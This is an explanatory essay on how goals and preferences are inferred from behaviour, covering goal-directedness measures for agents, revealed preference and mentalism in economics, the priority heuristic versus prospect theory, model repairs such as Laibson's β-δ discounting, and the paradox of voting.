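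A partial answer is to give elaborate goals a low prior probability. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each goal by the length of the shortest program that specifies it, with longer programs receiving less weight. A goal that lists every move then explains the behaviour no better than a device that lists every move. This brings the method back to Dennett's idea of compression. McGregor and colleagues also suspect that such contrived goals are rarely useful, but concede that their framework cannot yet rank one description above another.

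### How much does the mouse want the cheese?

A second measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, starts from a particular goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it is optimising that function predicts its behaviour well.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a grid. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The proposed utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

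The hypothesis has to allow for agents that are not very good at getting what they want. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the hypothesis assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its competence. In this example it predicts that

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β is a free parameter for competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it gets the cheese more and more reliably. The next step is to choose the β that predicts the mouse best. That is the one that makes the probability 0.8, which requires e^2β = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

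The prediction then earns the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Someone who knew nothing about the mouse would give each direction a probability of one half and score ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the improvement over that score, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random has a goal-directedness of zero. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the result, because the best β halves.

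A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They note that anyone who dislikes this can give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The score measures only fit, because β comes from the behaviour being scored. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can change when the mouse's circumstances do. They suggest that a "true" goal might be one that still predicts behaviour after such a change, whereas a spurious one predicts well only in the original setting.

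### The grid with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with a grid that contains no cheese. Every path through it is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. They conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

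The formula already contains the qualification. With no cheese, both directions have a utility of −1. The hypothesis that the mouse is after cheese then gives each direction a probability of one half for any value of β. These are the same probabilities as under complete ignorance, so the score is zero however the mouse moves. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, a system scores zero on any utility function it cannot affect. Their proof covers a stone that cannot move. It also covers another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it turns, as long as the utility depends only on whether the mouse falls in.

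Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in the empty grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed and the proof does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but this hardly weakens the measure. MacDermott and colleagues say that the score measures evidence, and that a system may have a goal for which there is no evidence. A hungry mouse searching an empty grid is a good example.

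This is more of a problem for someone who says that having a goal is nothing more than behaving in a way that fits it well. The hungry mouse surely wants cheese, but it scores zero in a grid without any. To say that the mouse wants cheese without appealing to anything hidden, a defender of the pattern view has to count what it would do if there were cheese. That seems reasonable, but it means that having the goal can't consist in a score from a single grid.

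### This cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger?

Rajcic and Søgaard's other main objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. In a grid with one piece of cheese, the same moves are best for all three goals, and the mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 on each. Even if the cheese satisfied its hunger only nine times in ten, the score for relief from hunger would still be 0.19, because a slightly higher β would compensate.

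A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues generalises this difficulty. Suppose the mouse can affect its hunger only by getting the cheese. Then the best score among all utility functions that depend on hunger cannot be higher than the best score among all those that depend on the cheese. So the measure can never favour the further goal over the means to it, even if relief from hunger is all the mouse wants. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets an observer find evidence of goals without looking far into the future.

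In one experiment, a narrow goal predicted behaviour better than the broader goal that had produced it. Researchers calculated the best way to move around a small grid with a cliff along one edge, for a reward that counted four neighbouring squares as equally good destinations. The behaviour scored 18.9 when measured against that reward, and 35.4 against the utility function that a neural network found to predict it best. The best route led to the nearest of the four squares, so a goal that included only those predicted the behaviour more precisely. An observer who assumed that the best-fitting goal was the real one would have been wrong about the reward. A defender of the pattern view could answer that the reward was the designers' goal, and that the resulting behaviour does aim at the nearest squares.

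MacDermott and colleagues agree that the score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. Any fixed behaviour gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing exactly those actions, so they advise against measuring a language model's goals by the text it produces. A system may also look aimless because the observer left out the variables it was aiming to affect.

Looking inside the system might help, and MacDermott and colleagues think this could eventually have advantages over watching its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard are doubtful. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that systems with the same goal can be quite different inside. But their networks only sorted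 points into two groups, so it is doubtful that they had goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard admit that they may have used the wrong kind of program to read the networks.

The objection about the empty grid therefore mostly fails, but the one about granularity holds against the measures. It is less clear that granularity also defeats the view behind them, because an experimenter can swap the cheese for another piece or feed the mouse beforehand. If a well-fed mouse ignores the cheese, that is evidence against its wanting cheese for its own sake. The mouse's responses to these changes are part of its behaviour, even if they don't appear in a grid with one piece of cheese and a hungry mouse.

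The same is true of people who give away £4. One may care about the stranger and another may want to look fair. If only the first would still give when no one could find out, their patterns of behaviour differ, so on this view their goals differ too. The view conflicts with common sense only about two people who would act alike in every possible situation, including in what they would confide to a friend. It implies that those two want the same thing, whatever they think or feel.

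## The view that motives are causes behind behaviour

Realists about motives think that a motive is a state of mind that helps to produce what a person does. On this view, behaviour is evidence of the motive, as a rash is evidence of measles, but it is not the motive itself. Two people who would act alike in every possible situation could therefore still want different things.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this position mentalism. They compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which physicists accept as real although nobody observes them directly. A mentalist can agree with Friedman that a formula for the £4 gift is useful if it predicts the woman's later gifts. But the mentalist will add that the formula could predict every gift she makes and still be wrong about why she makes them.

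### Can a preference explain the choice that defines it?

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argued influentially against defining people's preferences by their choices. Under that definition, a person whose choices are consistent always counts as maximising her own utility, whether she is a single-minded egoist, a "raving altruist" or a class-conscious militant. The claim that everyone maximises utility therefore follows from the definition and is not a discovery about human selfishness.

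Sen pointed out that the definition also makes explanation circular. A preference that explains a choice has to be something other than the choice, because nothing causes itself. Beck lists this argument from causality as one of the two objections philosophers of economics raise most often.

Sen thought the theory had content, since people can make inconsistent choices, but that it was hard to test in daily life. Someone who eats fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday may like variety, and by the time she faces the same menu again her tastes may have changed. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory of rational behaviour unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who thought it plainly false.

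Vredenburgh replies that a preference can explain by bringing many choices under one description, and this answers part of the complaint. We learn more about a student's eleventh choice from "She makes both people earn the same" than from the choice itself. But a friend who asks why she split the money evenly usually wants to know something else, such as whether she did it for the other person's sake or to avoid feeling guilty.

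The word "revealed" in "revealed preference" suggests that there is something to reveal. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* attributes this point to Sen, and adds that it is then an open question whether a person's behaviour expresses the inner state or hides it for strategic reasons. For example, a man who badly wants a rug may walk out of the shop so that the dealer will lower the price. A defender of revealed preference can correctly say that he chose further bargaining over paying now, but she can describe his options that way only if she has some idea what he is trying to do.

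### Sympathy and commitment

Sen also distinguished two ways other people's interests can move someone, sympathy and commitment. For example, you feel sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, whereas you show commitment if you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, even though knowing about it doesn't make you feel any worse off. He considered acting on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because a sympathetic person is herself pleased by other people's pleasure and pained by their pain.

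Either could produce the £4 gift. One giver enjoys the thought of the stranger's good luck, and would keep the money if the thought gave her no pleasure. Another believes that anyone who gets £10 by chance ought to share it, and would give £4 even if she expected no pleasure from it. Sen distinguished the two by asking whether the person would have made the same choice if she had expected another option to be better for her own welfare. If so, she acted from commitment.

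*On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) identifies a problem with Sen's first definition of commitment, which was choosing an act that one believes will bring less personal welfare than an available alternative. Suppose a giver rates her welfare at 10 if she keeps all £10 and at 9 if she gives away £4, counting 6 for the money she keeps and 3 for the pleasure of giving. She gives for that pleasure, although she knows that keeping the £10 would leave her slightly better off. Her selfishness is odd, but her act fits both Sen's first definition of commitment and his account of acting on sympathy. Peacock concludes that comparing amounts of welfare cannot distinguish commitment from sympathy. An act is committed if the person has a reason for it that would move her however she expected the act to affect her own welfare.

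Someone who thinks that goals are patterns in behaviour could accept most of this, since Sen's test concerns what the giver would do in other circumstances. They would still disagree with the realist about explanation. The realist says that the committed giver would still pass £4 even if it gave her no pleasure *because* she thinks she ought to share. On the pattern view, her thinking this consists in such facts about what she would do and say.

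### The guest who took the smaller apple

Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. His argument applies even to inconsistent choices, which an economist seems able to identify without asking about motives.

Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner-party guest who would normally take the larger of two apples. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, he takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and small apples, he takes the small one. This violates a standard condition called contraction consistency, which requires someone who picks an option from a set to pick it again when a rejected option is removed. No ranking of the three apples can produce both choices, because the first requires medium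 to rank above small and the second requires the reverse. Yet the guest is not confused, because he is consistently avoiding the biggest apple on offer.

The woman passed £4 in one round and £1 in the next, when the experimenter was doubling her gifts. Judging these choices inconsistent also required an outside assumption, that she counted more money for either person as an improvement.

An economist can make the guest's choices consistent again by treating "the medium apple when it is the biggest" and "the medium apple when it is not" as different options. Dietrich and List point out that several explanations then fit the same choices. The guest might have elaborate preferences over combinations of apples and plates, follow a norm of politeness, or want his hosts to think well of him. They hold that one of these can still be the correct explanation, because his thoughts and experiences would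 be different in each case, and so would his honest answers if asked.

The explanations may also imply different choices in other situations. A guest who only wants his hosts' esteem might take the large apple if he were alone in the kitchen, while one who has fully absorbed the norm might still leave it for someone else. A defender of the pattern view would count what the guest would do in the kitchen as part of the pattern. The example is a bigger problem for economists such as Gul and Pesendorfer, who accept only choices as evidence and so cannot use what the guest says.

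### A generous gift from a selfish person

The other common objection Beck lists is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, and so reveal neither by themselves. Suppose a completely selfish woman misreads the instructions for the dictator game and thinks the experimenter will pay a £5 bonus to anyone who passes at least £4. She expects to end up with £11 if she passes £4 and only £10 if she passes nothing, so she passes £4. An observer who assumes she understood the rules will conclude that she cares about the stranger, while one who assumes she is selfish will conclude that she misunderstood. Repeating the game will not show which conclusion is right as long as she keeps her false belief, because she will pass £4 every time.

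The problem arises even when nobody is mistaken. A man might turn down a ticket that pays £30 if a certain horse wins, and take £10 instead. He may care only about average winnings and give the horse one chance in four, which makes the ticket worth £7.50 to him. Or he may give the horse an even chance but have a utility equal to the square root of his winnings. The ticket's expected utility is then ½ × √30, or about 2.74, while the utility of the £10 is √10, or about 3.16. An economist who already knew either his utility or the odds he gives the horse could learn something about the other from his refusal.

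Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon revealed preference, and thinks that games show the difficulty especially clearly. For instance, a woman may prefer meeting her friend at the café to meeting him at the bar, but go to the bar because she expects to find him there. She can't choose between the two meetings because he decides where he goes, so what she does depends on what she thinks he will do.

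This argument works against the strict version of revealed preference, which uses only choices, but not against Thoma's version, because she lets the economist describe each option as the chooser sees it. Hausman suggests that economists adopted the strict version because they rightly wanted their theories to be testable, but wrongly concluded that the theories must not mention subjective states. The hypothesis that the selfish woman expects a bonus mentions a subjective state and is easy to test. The experimenter can ask her to repeat the rules, or tell her that there is no bonus and see whether she keeps giving.

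### Chomsky, Skinner and the archaeologist's pots

Dietrich and List base their case mainly on how other sciences work. In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists and linguists tried to explain behaviour without referring to minds. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield expected his colleagues to show that a speaker has no ideas and that "the noise is sufficient". The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech and other behaviour by a person's history of stimuli and rewards.

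Noam Chomsky criticised Skinner in 1959, and behaviourism has since lost its dominance in both fields. As Dietrich and List summarise his argument, it is hard to explain how children learn to talk if we treat them as systems that only respond to stimuli, with no inborn capacity for language. Children make grammatical mistakes, but they hardly ever make some of the mistakes that random trial and error would produce.

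Dietrich and List think that Gul and Pesendorfer's "mindless economics" repeats the programme that failed in those fields. In their view, it confuses two claims. The first is about evidence, that economists should test theories only against choices. The second is about content, that a theory means nothing more than what it implies about choices. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that the theories are about minds. Archaeologists, for example, have to rely on old pots and broken tools to find out how people lived.

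Dietrich and List also see no reason to accept the restriction. Sciences keep acquiring new kinds of evidence as instruments and experiments improve, and physicists were committed to the Higgs boson long before anyone detected it. Economists could likewise use what people say or measurements of their bodies. Dietrich and List still reject replacing economics with brain science, because they think that explanations in terms of beliefs and preferences work at a different level from explanations in terms of neurons.

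Their positive argument starts from a rule they think scientists normally follow. If the best theory in a field cannot be true unless something exists, scientists provisionally accept that it exists, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theory. Nearly every theory of individual decisions contains something that functions as a preference or a belief. So economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real. The models may still simplify them, as a physicist's model simplifies a planet.

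The comparison with Chomsky supports a weaker claim than this. His evidence was behaviour, namely how children speak. The inborn capacity was a good hypothesis because it explained why children don't make certain mistakes, an absence that an account based on trial and error gave no reason to expect. A motive could be a good hypothesis for the same reason, but choosing a formula's weight to match a £4 gift does not yet show that it is.

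The argument also depends heavily on the words "best theory". Economists apply maximisation models to firms and pigeons, and Friedman applied one to leaves, which have no preferences. Dietrich and List could answer that botanists have a better theory of leaves. They would then have to show that no theory without preferences explains people's behaviour better than one with them.

### Watching people choose

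To decide between explanations that fit the same choices, Dietrich and List recommend collecting more kinds of evidence, including verbal reports and other psychological data. One kind that matters a good deal in the study of decisions is evidence of process: which pieces of information a person looks at, in what order and for how long. An experimenter can hide the numbers behind boxes on a screen and record which ones the participant opens, or follow her eyes with a camera. (Some researchers examine the internal states of AI systems for similar reasons.)

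*Principle of Revealed Preference* contains a case in which such evidence would help. A decision maker receives the files of two candidates, A and B, piled in alphabetical order, and chooses A. An observer may infer that the decision maker thinks A is better. In fact he ignores what is in the files and takes whichever is on top. A camera would show that he never opened either file. The observer could also find this out by reversing the pile, but would first have to suspect that the order mattered.

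Researchers have argued at length about the process people use to choose between gambles. Many economists explain these choices with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to account for choices that violate expected utility theory. Someone who literally followed the theory would replace every probability with a decision weight and every sum of money with a subjective value. She would multiply each value by its weight, add up the results for each gamble, and choose the gamble with the higher total.

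Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, doubt that anyone would defend this as a realistic account of how people decide. They describe prospect theory as the latest stage of a long "repair program". In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli kept averaging over outcomes but transformed the sums of money, and Kahneman and Tversky later transformed the probabilities too. Berg and Gigerenzer complain that each repair made the formula fit more choices, while nobody asked how people actually choose.

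Gigerenzer had already helped to design an alternative. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people compare gambles one feature at a time and stop as soon as they find a big enough difference. Moscati illustrates it with these two gambles:

- A gives a 10 per cent chance of $120 and a 90 per cent chance of nothing.
- B gives a 15 per cent chance of $50 and an 85 per cent chance of $5.

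A person who uses the heuristic goes through the following steps.

1. She compares the worst outcomes, which are $0 and $5. If they differed by at least a tenth of the highest prize in either gamble, which here is $12, she would take the gamble with the better worst outcome. They differ by only $5, so she goes on.
2. She compares the probabilities of the worst outcomes, 90 and 85 per cent. If they differed by at least 10 percentage points, she would take the gamble whose worst outcome was less likely. They differ by 5 points, so she goes on.
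3. She compares the best outcomes. Since $120 is more than $50, she takes A.

If the best outcomes had been equal, she would have taken the gamble with the better chance of the best outcome. She never weighs a larger prize against a smaller chance of getting it.

Prospect theory can lead to the same choice. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount, but treats a 10 per cent chance as 19 per cent and a 15 per cent chance as 23 per cent. Gamble A scores 0.19 × 120 = 22.80, and B scores 0.23 × 50 + 0.77 × 5 = 15.35, so she takes A.

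If B's smaller prize is raised from $5 to $15, the heuristic stops at its first step and picks B, because $15 is more than a tenth of $120. With the same weights as before, prospect theory gives B a score of 0.23 × 50 + 0.77 × 15 = 23.05, just above A's. We therefore cannot tell from her choices in the two problems which procedure she used.

Her eye movements and decision times might show which method she uses. If she follows the heuristic, she should look back and forth between the gambles, comparing prize with prize and probability with probability. She should also decide faster in the second problem, where she doesn't need to look at any probability. If she multiplies and adds, she should look back and forth between each prize and its probability, and take about as long on the second problem as on the first.

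*An empirical test of the priority heuristic against cumulative prospect theory* (Glöckner and Betsch, 2008) reported three studies that compared the heuristic with a later version of prospect theory. The studies used problems that could distinguish the two models, and recorded what people chose, how long they took and how they searched for information. The results on all three measures conflicted with the heuristic, and prospect theory explained them better.

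This is good evidence that people did not generally use the heuristic on those problems, however well it predicts choices elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that they multiplied and added, because someone who forms a rough overall impression of each gamble would also look at all the numbers, and might well choose as prospect theory predicts. Berg and Gigerenzer cite other works, going back to 1978, as evidence that people do not weigh and add up everything they know about a gamble.

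### Is every model too demanding?

Moscati's objection that the newer models are too demanding applies to prospect theory and the priority heuristic alike.

In prospect theory, the chooser has to imagine receiving each possible prize and put a number on how much she would value it. She then has to do calculations that specialists find difficult and struggle to teach to graduate students. Moscati also finds the decision weights puzzling as a description of thought. A person who turns a 10 per cent chance into 19 per cent has to start from the 10 per cent, so she must know that 19 per cent is wrong.

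Economists sometimes avoid these sums by saying only that a person ranks the gambles and takes the one she ranks highest. Moscati replies that real people do not have the complete and stable rankings this requires. They are often undecided. They seem more cautious when they insure their homes than when they insure their cars, and some rank the same two gambles differently depending on how the experimenter elicits the ranking.

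The heuristic is easier, but Moscati thinks it is still too hard. The chooser has to work out a tenth of the highest prize and compare it with the difference between the worst outcomes. She would also first have to check whether the heuristic applies, because Brandstätter and colleagues do not expect people to use it when one gamble's average payoff is at least twice the other's. It applies in the example, where the averages are $12 and $11.75. But to know this, she would have to estimate both averages, which means looking at all the probabilities before starting a heuristic meant to let her ignore some of them. Simpler rules exist, such as taking the gamble with the higher minimum, but Moscati notes that they do not account well for the choices people make in experiments.

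One answer is that the mind does the calculations unconsciously. A fielder who runs to where a ball will land could not solve the equations on paper, and research on how bad people are at arithmetic mostly concerns deliberate sums. Moscati calls this answer a roundabout admission that the model is only as-if, on the grounds that the only evidence for an unconscious process is that it accounts for people's choices. He seems to be wrong about this, because the order in which people look at the numbers and the time they take are also evidence of unconscious processes, and they can count against a model that predicts the choices correctly.

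The philosopher Uskali Mäki's "minimal realism", which Moscati discusses, offers another answer. According to Mäki, a model full of false assumptions can still isolate a real mechanism, and a realist only has to suppose that it might. Moscati objects that scientists would already need to know the mechanism to build a model that contains it. That requirement is too strong, since researchers can guess at a mechanism, work out what else it would imply and then check, as Glöckner and Betsch did with the heuristic.

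Moscati's reply to Dietrich and List is stronger. They tell economists to believe in whatever the best theory of decisions requires, but he sees several respectable theories that require different things. One version of expected utility theory implies that people choose by ranking gambles, while the priority heuristic implies that they don't. Psychologists often explain the same choices by personality or passing emotions. Anyone who believed in everything these theories require would contradict herself.

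A realist's best answer is to give up the details and keep what the theories share. Prospect theory and the priority heuristic differ on how a person combines prizes and probabilities, but both assume she wants more money rather than less. She can want money without multiplying anything, just as she can be hungry without counting calories. Moscati's argument is about whole decision mechanisms, and it is much stronger against the belief that people literally compute the sums or apply the cut-offs than against the belief that they have the motives.

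Moscati is less hostile to realism than his defence of as-if models may suggest. He accepts that people's minds exist independently of economists' theories. His case against current models also relies on introspection and psychological research, which are evidence about what happens inside people. He could not argue this way if he thought there was nothing behind people's choices to be right or wrong about.

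### How someone chose, and what for

Evidence about how a person decides is most useful for ruling explanations out, because she cannot act on information she does not have. Suppose an experimenter repeats Andreoni and Miller's token study, but students must open a box on the screen to see what a token is worth to the stranger. A student who never opens the box cannot be trying to make both people earn the same. She could still be maximising the formula for concern for the stranger, since passing the same share of the tokens maximises it whatever they are worth.

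The experimenter learns less from a student who does open the box, studies the number and passes just enough tokens to equalise the payoffs. He now knows roughly how she reached her choice, and can rule out that she picked a share without considering the result. But he still cannot tell whether she hates inequality or only worries about what he will think of her, because either motive could lead her to look at the same figures in the same order and do the same sum.

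## Adding an objective to rescue a model, with voting as the example

People sometimes do things that a model of their goals did not predict. A researcher can then drop the assumption that they maximise anything, or change the objective they are assumed to maximise. Economists and political scientists usually change the objective, for instance by adding a sense of duty to explain why people vote when one vote is very unlikely to decide the election. Critics object that a theory explains nothing if its users can always repair it, and defenders reply that every science repairs its theories.

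### Money and utility

Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, thinks both sides often confuse two claims. One is that people maximise their pay-offs, by which he means rewards that an experimenter can state in advance, usually sums of money. The other is that people maximise their utility, which nobody can observe.

Hodgson thinks experiments have refuted the claim about pay-offs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. Real players often offer much more and reject low offers, and how they play varies across cultures.

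Hodgson argues that no experiment could refute the claim that people maximise utility, because its defenders can always add something to the utility function. Suppose a woman takes $10 for certain instead of a 2 per cent chance of $1,000, which is worth $20 on average. She gives up average winnings, but she may still be maximising her utility if she dislikes long shots. Showing that her choices are inconsistent would not refute the claim either. Hodgson writes utility as U = f(X, E), where X is what a person consumes and E is everything else about her situation. Even if f never changes, E always does, so a defender can attribute any apparent inconsistency to E, including a switch from fish to lamb like the one in Sen's example.

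Hodgson argues that the claim about utility is not true by definition, since people might not be maximising anything, but that we could never discover this from their behaviour. Every science relies on a few claims that nobody can refute, such as the principle that every event has a cause, so he does not consider this one worthless for that reason. He objects that it explains too little. We could say that a chicken crossed the road "to maximise its utility", but this explains nothing about chickens or roads. Some economists have applied the same idea to bacteria and bears, so it can hardly explain what is distinctive about people.

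His argument about E would also apply to chemistry, since no two experiments there take place in exactly the same circumstances. But chemists say in advance which circumstances matter, and their theories can then fail. Economists can do this too. Andreoni and Miller assumed that their students cared only about how much money each person received, and found 18 for whom no objective of that kind fit every choice.

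*Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction in general terms. It calls expected utility maximisation a conceptual framework. Evidence cannot refute the framework, but an economist can turn it into a testable theory by specifying, among other things, what may enter the utility function. Hodgson is right that the framework cannot be refuted, but that alone does not make the theories within it empty. Whether they are empty depends on what economists do when one of them fails.

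### Repairs, good and bad

Berg and Gigerenzer begin their history of the "repair program" with a puzzle about gambling. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays £2 if that takes one toss, £4 if it takes two, £8 if it takes three, and so on. Each prize is twice the last and half as likely, so each adds £1 to the average winnings, which are therefore infinite. Someone who maximised average winnings would pay any price to play, but few people would pay even £20. To solve the puzzle, Daniel Bernoulli supposed that people maximise the average logarithm of money instead. The average logarithm of the prize is 2 ln 2, or ln 4, so such a person would value the game at £4.

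Berg and Gigerenzer found the goal of this repair, and of the later one that produced prospect theory, in some ways "more statistical than intellectual". Adding a free parameter to a model while keeping everything else the same cannot worsen its best fit to the old data, so a better fit is weak evidence that the parameter represents anything in people's minds.

The economist Matthew Rabin was more hopeful about this practice. In a 1998 article that Berg and Gigerenzer quote, he wrote that psychology could teach economists about "the true form of the function U(x)". If people do have such a function, a failed prediction is useful information about it, and an economist who refused to change the formula would be ignoring that information. Berg and Gigerenzer think this assumes too much. The usual assumptions about utility functions imply, for example, that some quantity of ice cream would compensate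 a woman for losing nearly all her time with her grandmother. If that is absurd, the formula combines the things she values in the wrong way, and adding more of them will not fix it.

Berg and Gigerenzer concede that the method has one advantage. When the new model contains the old one as a special case, economists can test the old one cleanly. David Laibson's 1997 model of impulsiveness, one of their examples, contains the standard model in this way. In the standard model, a person values a reward less the longer she has to wait, by a constant factor δ for each day. Laibson added a factor β that multiplies every future reward but not an immediate one. Suppose a woman prefers £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but prefers £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days. If we score rewards by their amounts, both choices in the standard model depend on whether 100 is greater than 110δ, so no value of δ fits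 both. With δ at 1 and β at 0.8, tomorrow's £110 is worth £88 to her, less than £100 today. The two distant payments are worth £88 and £80, so she prefers to wait for the larger one.

The standard model is the special case in which β is 1. An economist can estimate β from many people's choices and check whether it differs from 1 by more than chance would explain. If it does, the standard model is wrong about those people, but it doesn't follow that Laibson's is right. To test his model, the economist needs choices not used to estimate β. For instance, if his model is right and the woman knows herself well, she will expect to give in and take the £100 on the thirtieth day, so she should be willing to pay up to £8 now to bind herself to wait.

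Gilboa and colleagues liken the behavioural economists' additions to what the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called a "protective belt", the further assumptions that scientists revise to defend a framework when a prediction fails. On this account, it is normal science to add non-material rewards to the utility function after people reject low offers in the ultimatum game. But Gilboa and colleagues also warn that a model that accommodates more kinds of behaviour rules out fewer, and they are not sure that behavioural economics predicts better than the theories it set out to improve.

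The history of astronomy suggests when such a repair deserves credit. Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, so they supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated the planet's position, and in 1846 they found Neptune close by. When Mercury strayed as well, some astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. It too would have made Newton's theory fit, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit without it. Astronomers proposed both planets after the fact, but they then saw Neptune through a telescope, so their evidence for it no longer came only from Uranus's orbit.

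### Why some defenders of maximisation refuse to add tastes

Stigler and Becker firmly defended maximisation, but they rejected the easiest way of repairing it, which is to assume that tastes differ or change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed that economists treat tastes like the Rocky Mountains, as there from year to year and the same for everyone. If people behave differently from one another, or from how they used to behave, economists should look for differences in prices and incomes. In their view, an economist who stops at a difference in taste hands the problem to some other discipline. They claimed that assumptions about differing or changing tastes had never explained any important behaviour, and were only "a convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis had got stuck.

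Music is one of Stigler and Becker's test cases. The more good music a woman hears, the more she tends to want, which looks like a change in her tastes. They suppose instead that she always wanted the same thing, the appreciation of music, which she produces from her time and her skill as a listener. Listening builds that skill, so an hour of music gives her more appreciation than it used to. Because the same amount of appreciation now takes less time, she consumes more of it, as she would of anything whose price had fallen. They add that this may explain why educated people listen to more good music, and why the habit may weaken in old age, when people have fewer years left to use any new skill.

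Skill of this kind is probably not much easier to observe than a taste for music. Stigler and Becker face the same problem with fashion. They say that people buy the latest clothes to gain social distinction, or "style", and admit that this sounds somewhat circular. An economist could protect the assumption of constant tastes from all evidence by adjusting people's hidden skills, just as others protect utility by adjusting tastes.

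A better defence of adding an objective is that it has implications for other behaviour. If people follow fashion to gain distinction, there should be fashions in things that others can see, such as clothes, but not in hidden things such as car pistons. Someone who takes this approach will also check ordinary explanations before adding an objective. If turnout is low in a district, for example, she will find out how far away the polling station is before deciding that the residents have a weaker sense of duty.

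### What one vote is worth

Political scientists have argued about added objectives mostly in connection with voting. In the simplest model, which Dowding sets out in *Is it Rational to Vote?* (2005), a person votes only if

pB > C

where p is the probability that her vote decides the election, B is what her side's victory is worth to her, and C is the cost of voting.

Iain McLean put p at 0.00000006 for a British general election, or about one in 17 million. If voting costs a woman £1 in time and travel, she should vote only if B is more than £1 ÷ 0.00000006, which is about £16.7 million. Hardly anyone would gain that much from an election, so the model implies that hardly anyone votes, yet millions of people do. Political scientists call this the paradox of voting, but Dowding quotes a colleague, Carling, who thought "the false theory of voting" would be a more honest name.

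Estimates of p differ enormously. Dennis Mueller gave 0.00006 for an American presidential election, which means a cost of $1 requires a B of only about $16,700. But he assumed that each voter was equally likely to choose either candidate. Carling calculated that if the probability is 0.499 instead of 0.5, p falls to about 10⁻⁹⁰, because among 100 million voters even this tiny bias gives one candidate an expected lead of 200,000 votes, about 20 times the typical random variation. Forecasting models based on real elections put p at around one in 10 million, which would require a B of $10 million.

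### Rescues that add no objective

Dowding sorts the replies to this problem into five types. One is to stop trying to explain why people vote and claim only that the model predicts changes in turnout. Three others keep the formula but change what goes into C, B or p.

Several theorists have argued that voting costs so little that people ignore the cost. Yet people are less likely to vote if they live far from the polling station or have to apply to register. And because p is so small, assuming a lower cost does not help the model much. With McLean's figure for p, even a cost of one penny requires B to be more than £167,000.

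Howard Margolis suggested that B might be very large because voters care about other people. This argument works better than Dowding allows. Suppose a woman thinks her party would make each of 60 million people 28p better off, and she cares about each of them as much as herself. B is then £16.8 million, which is just enough to justify voting at McLean's value of p. But McLean recognised that his figure was generous, and the argument fails badly where everyone knows who will win. In Easington, which Labour won by 30,012 votes in 1997, no plausible concern for other people would make it worth £1 to try to decide the result.

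Voters may also overestimate p, and surveys suggest they do so massively. But when researchers ask people why they vote, few mention the chance of deciding the election. John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina proposed that voters ignore p altogether and try to avoid the greatest possible regret. If the right result is worth £1,000 to a woman and voting costs her £1, her greatest possible regret is £999, from staying at home when her vote would have decided the election. If she votes and makes no difference, she regrets only the £1, so she votes. But the rule is meant for when people cannot judge the odds, and Dowding objects that it can't explain turnout in safe seats such as Easington, where the result is hardly in doubt. Because the rule ignores p, it also can't explain why more people vote in close elections. And it implies that turnout should rise whenever an extremist stands, even one with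 hardly any support.

Other theorists have changed their assumptions about how voters reason about each other. If nobody else voted, one vote would decide the election, so p, the probability that a vote is decisive, depends on what other people do. Some models based on this idea produce high turnout, but turnout falls once voters are unsure of one another's preferences and costs. Robert Grafstein argued that a woman should vote because doing so is evidence that people like her will vote too. Dowding replies that her voting does not cause similar people to vote, just as her going for a walk would not cause them to go for one.

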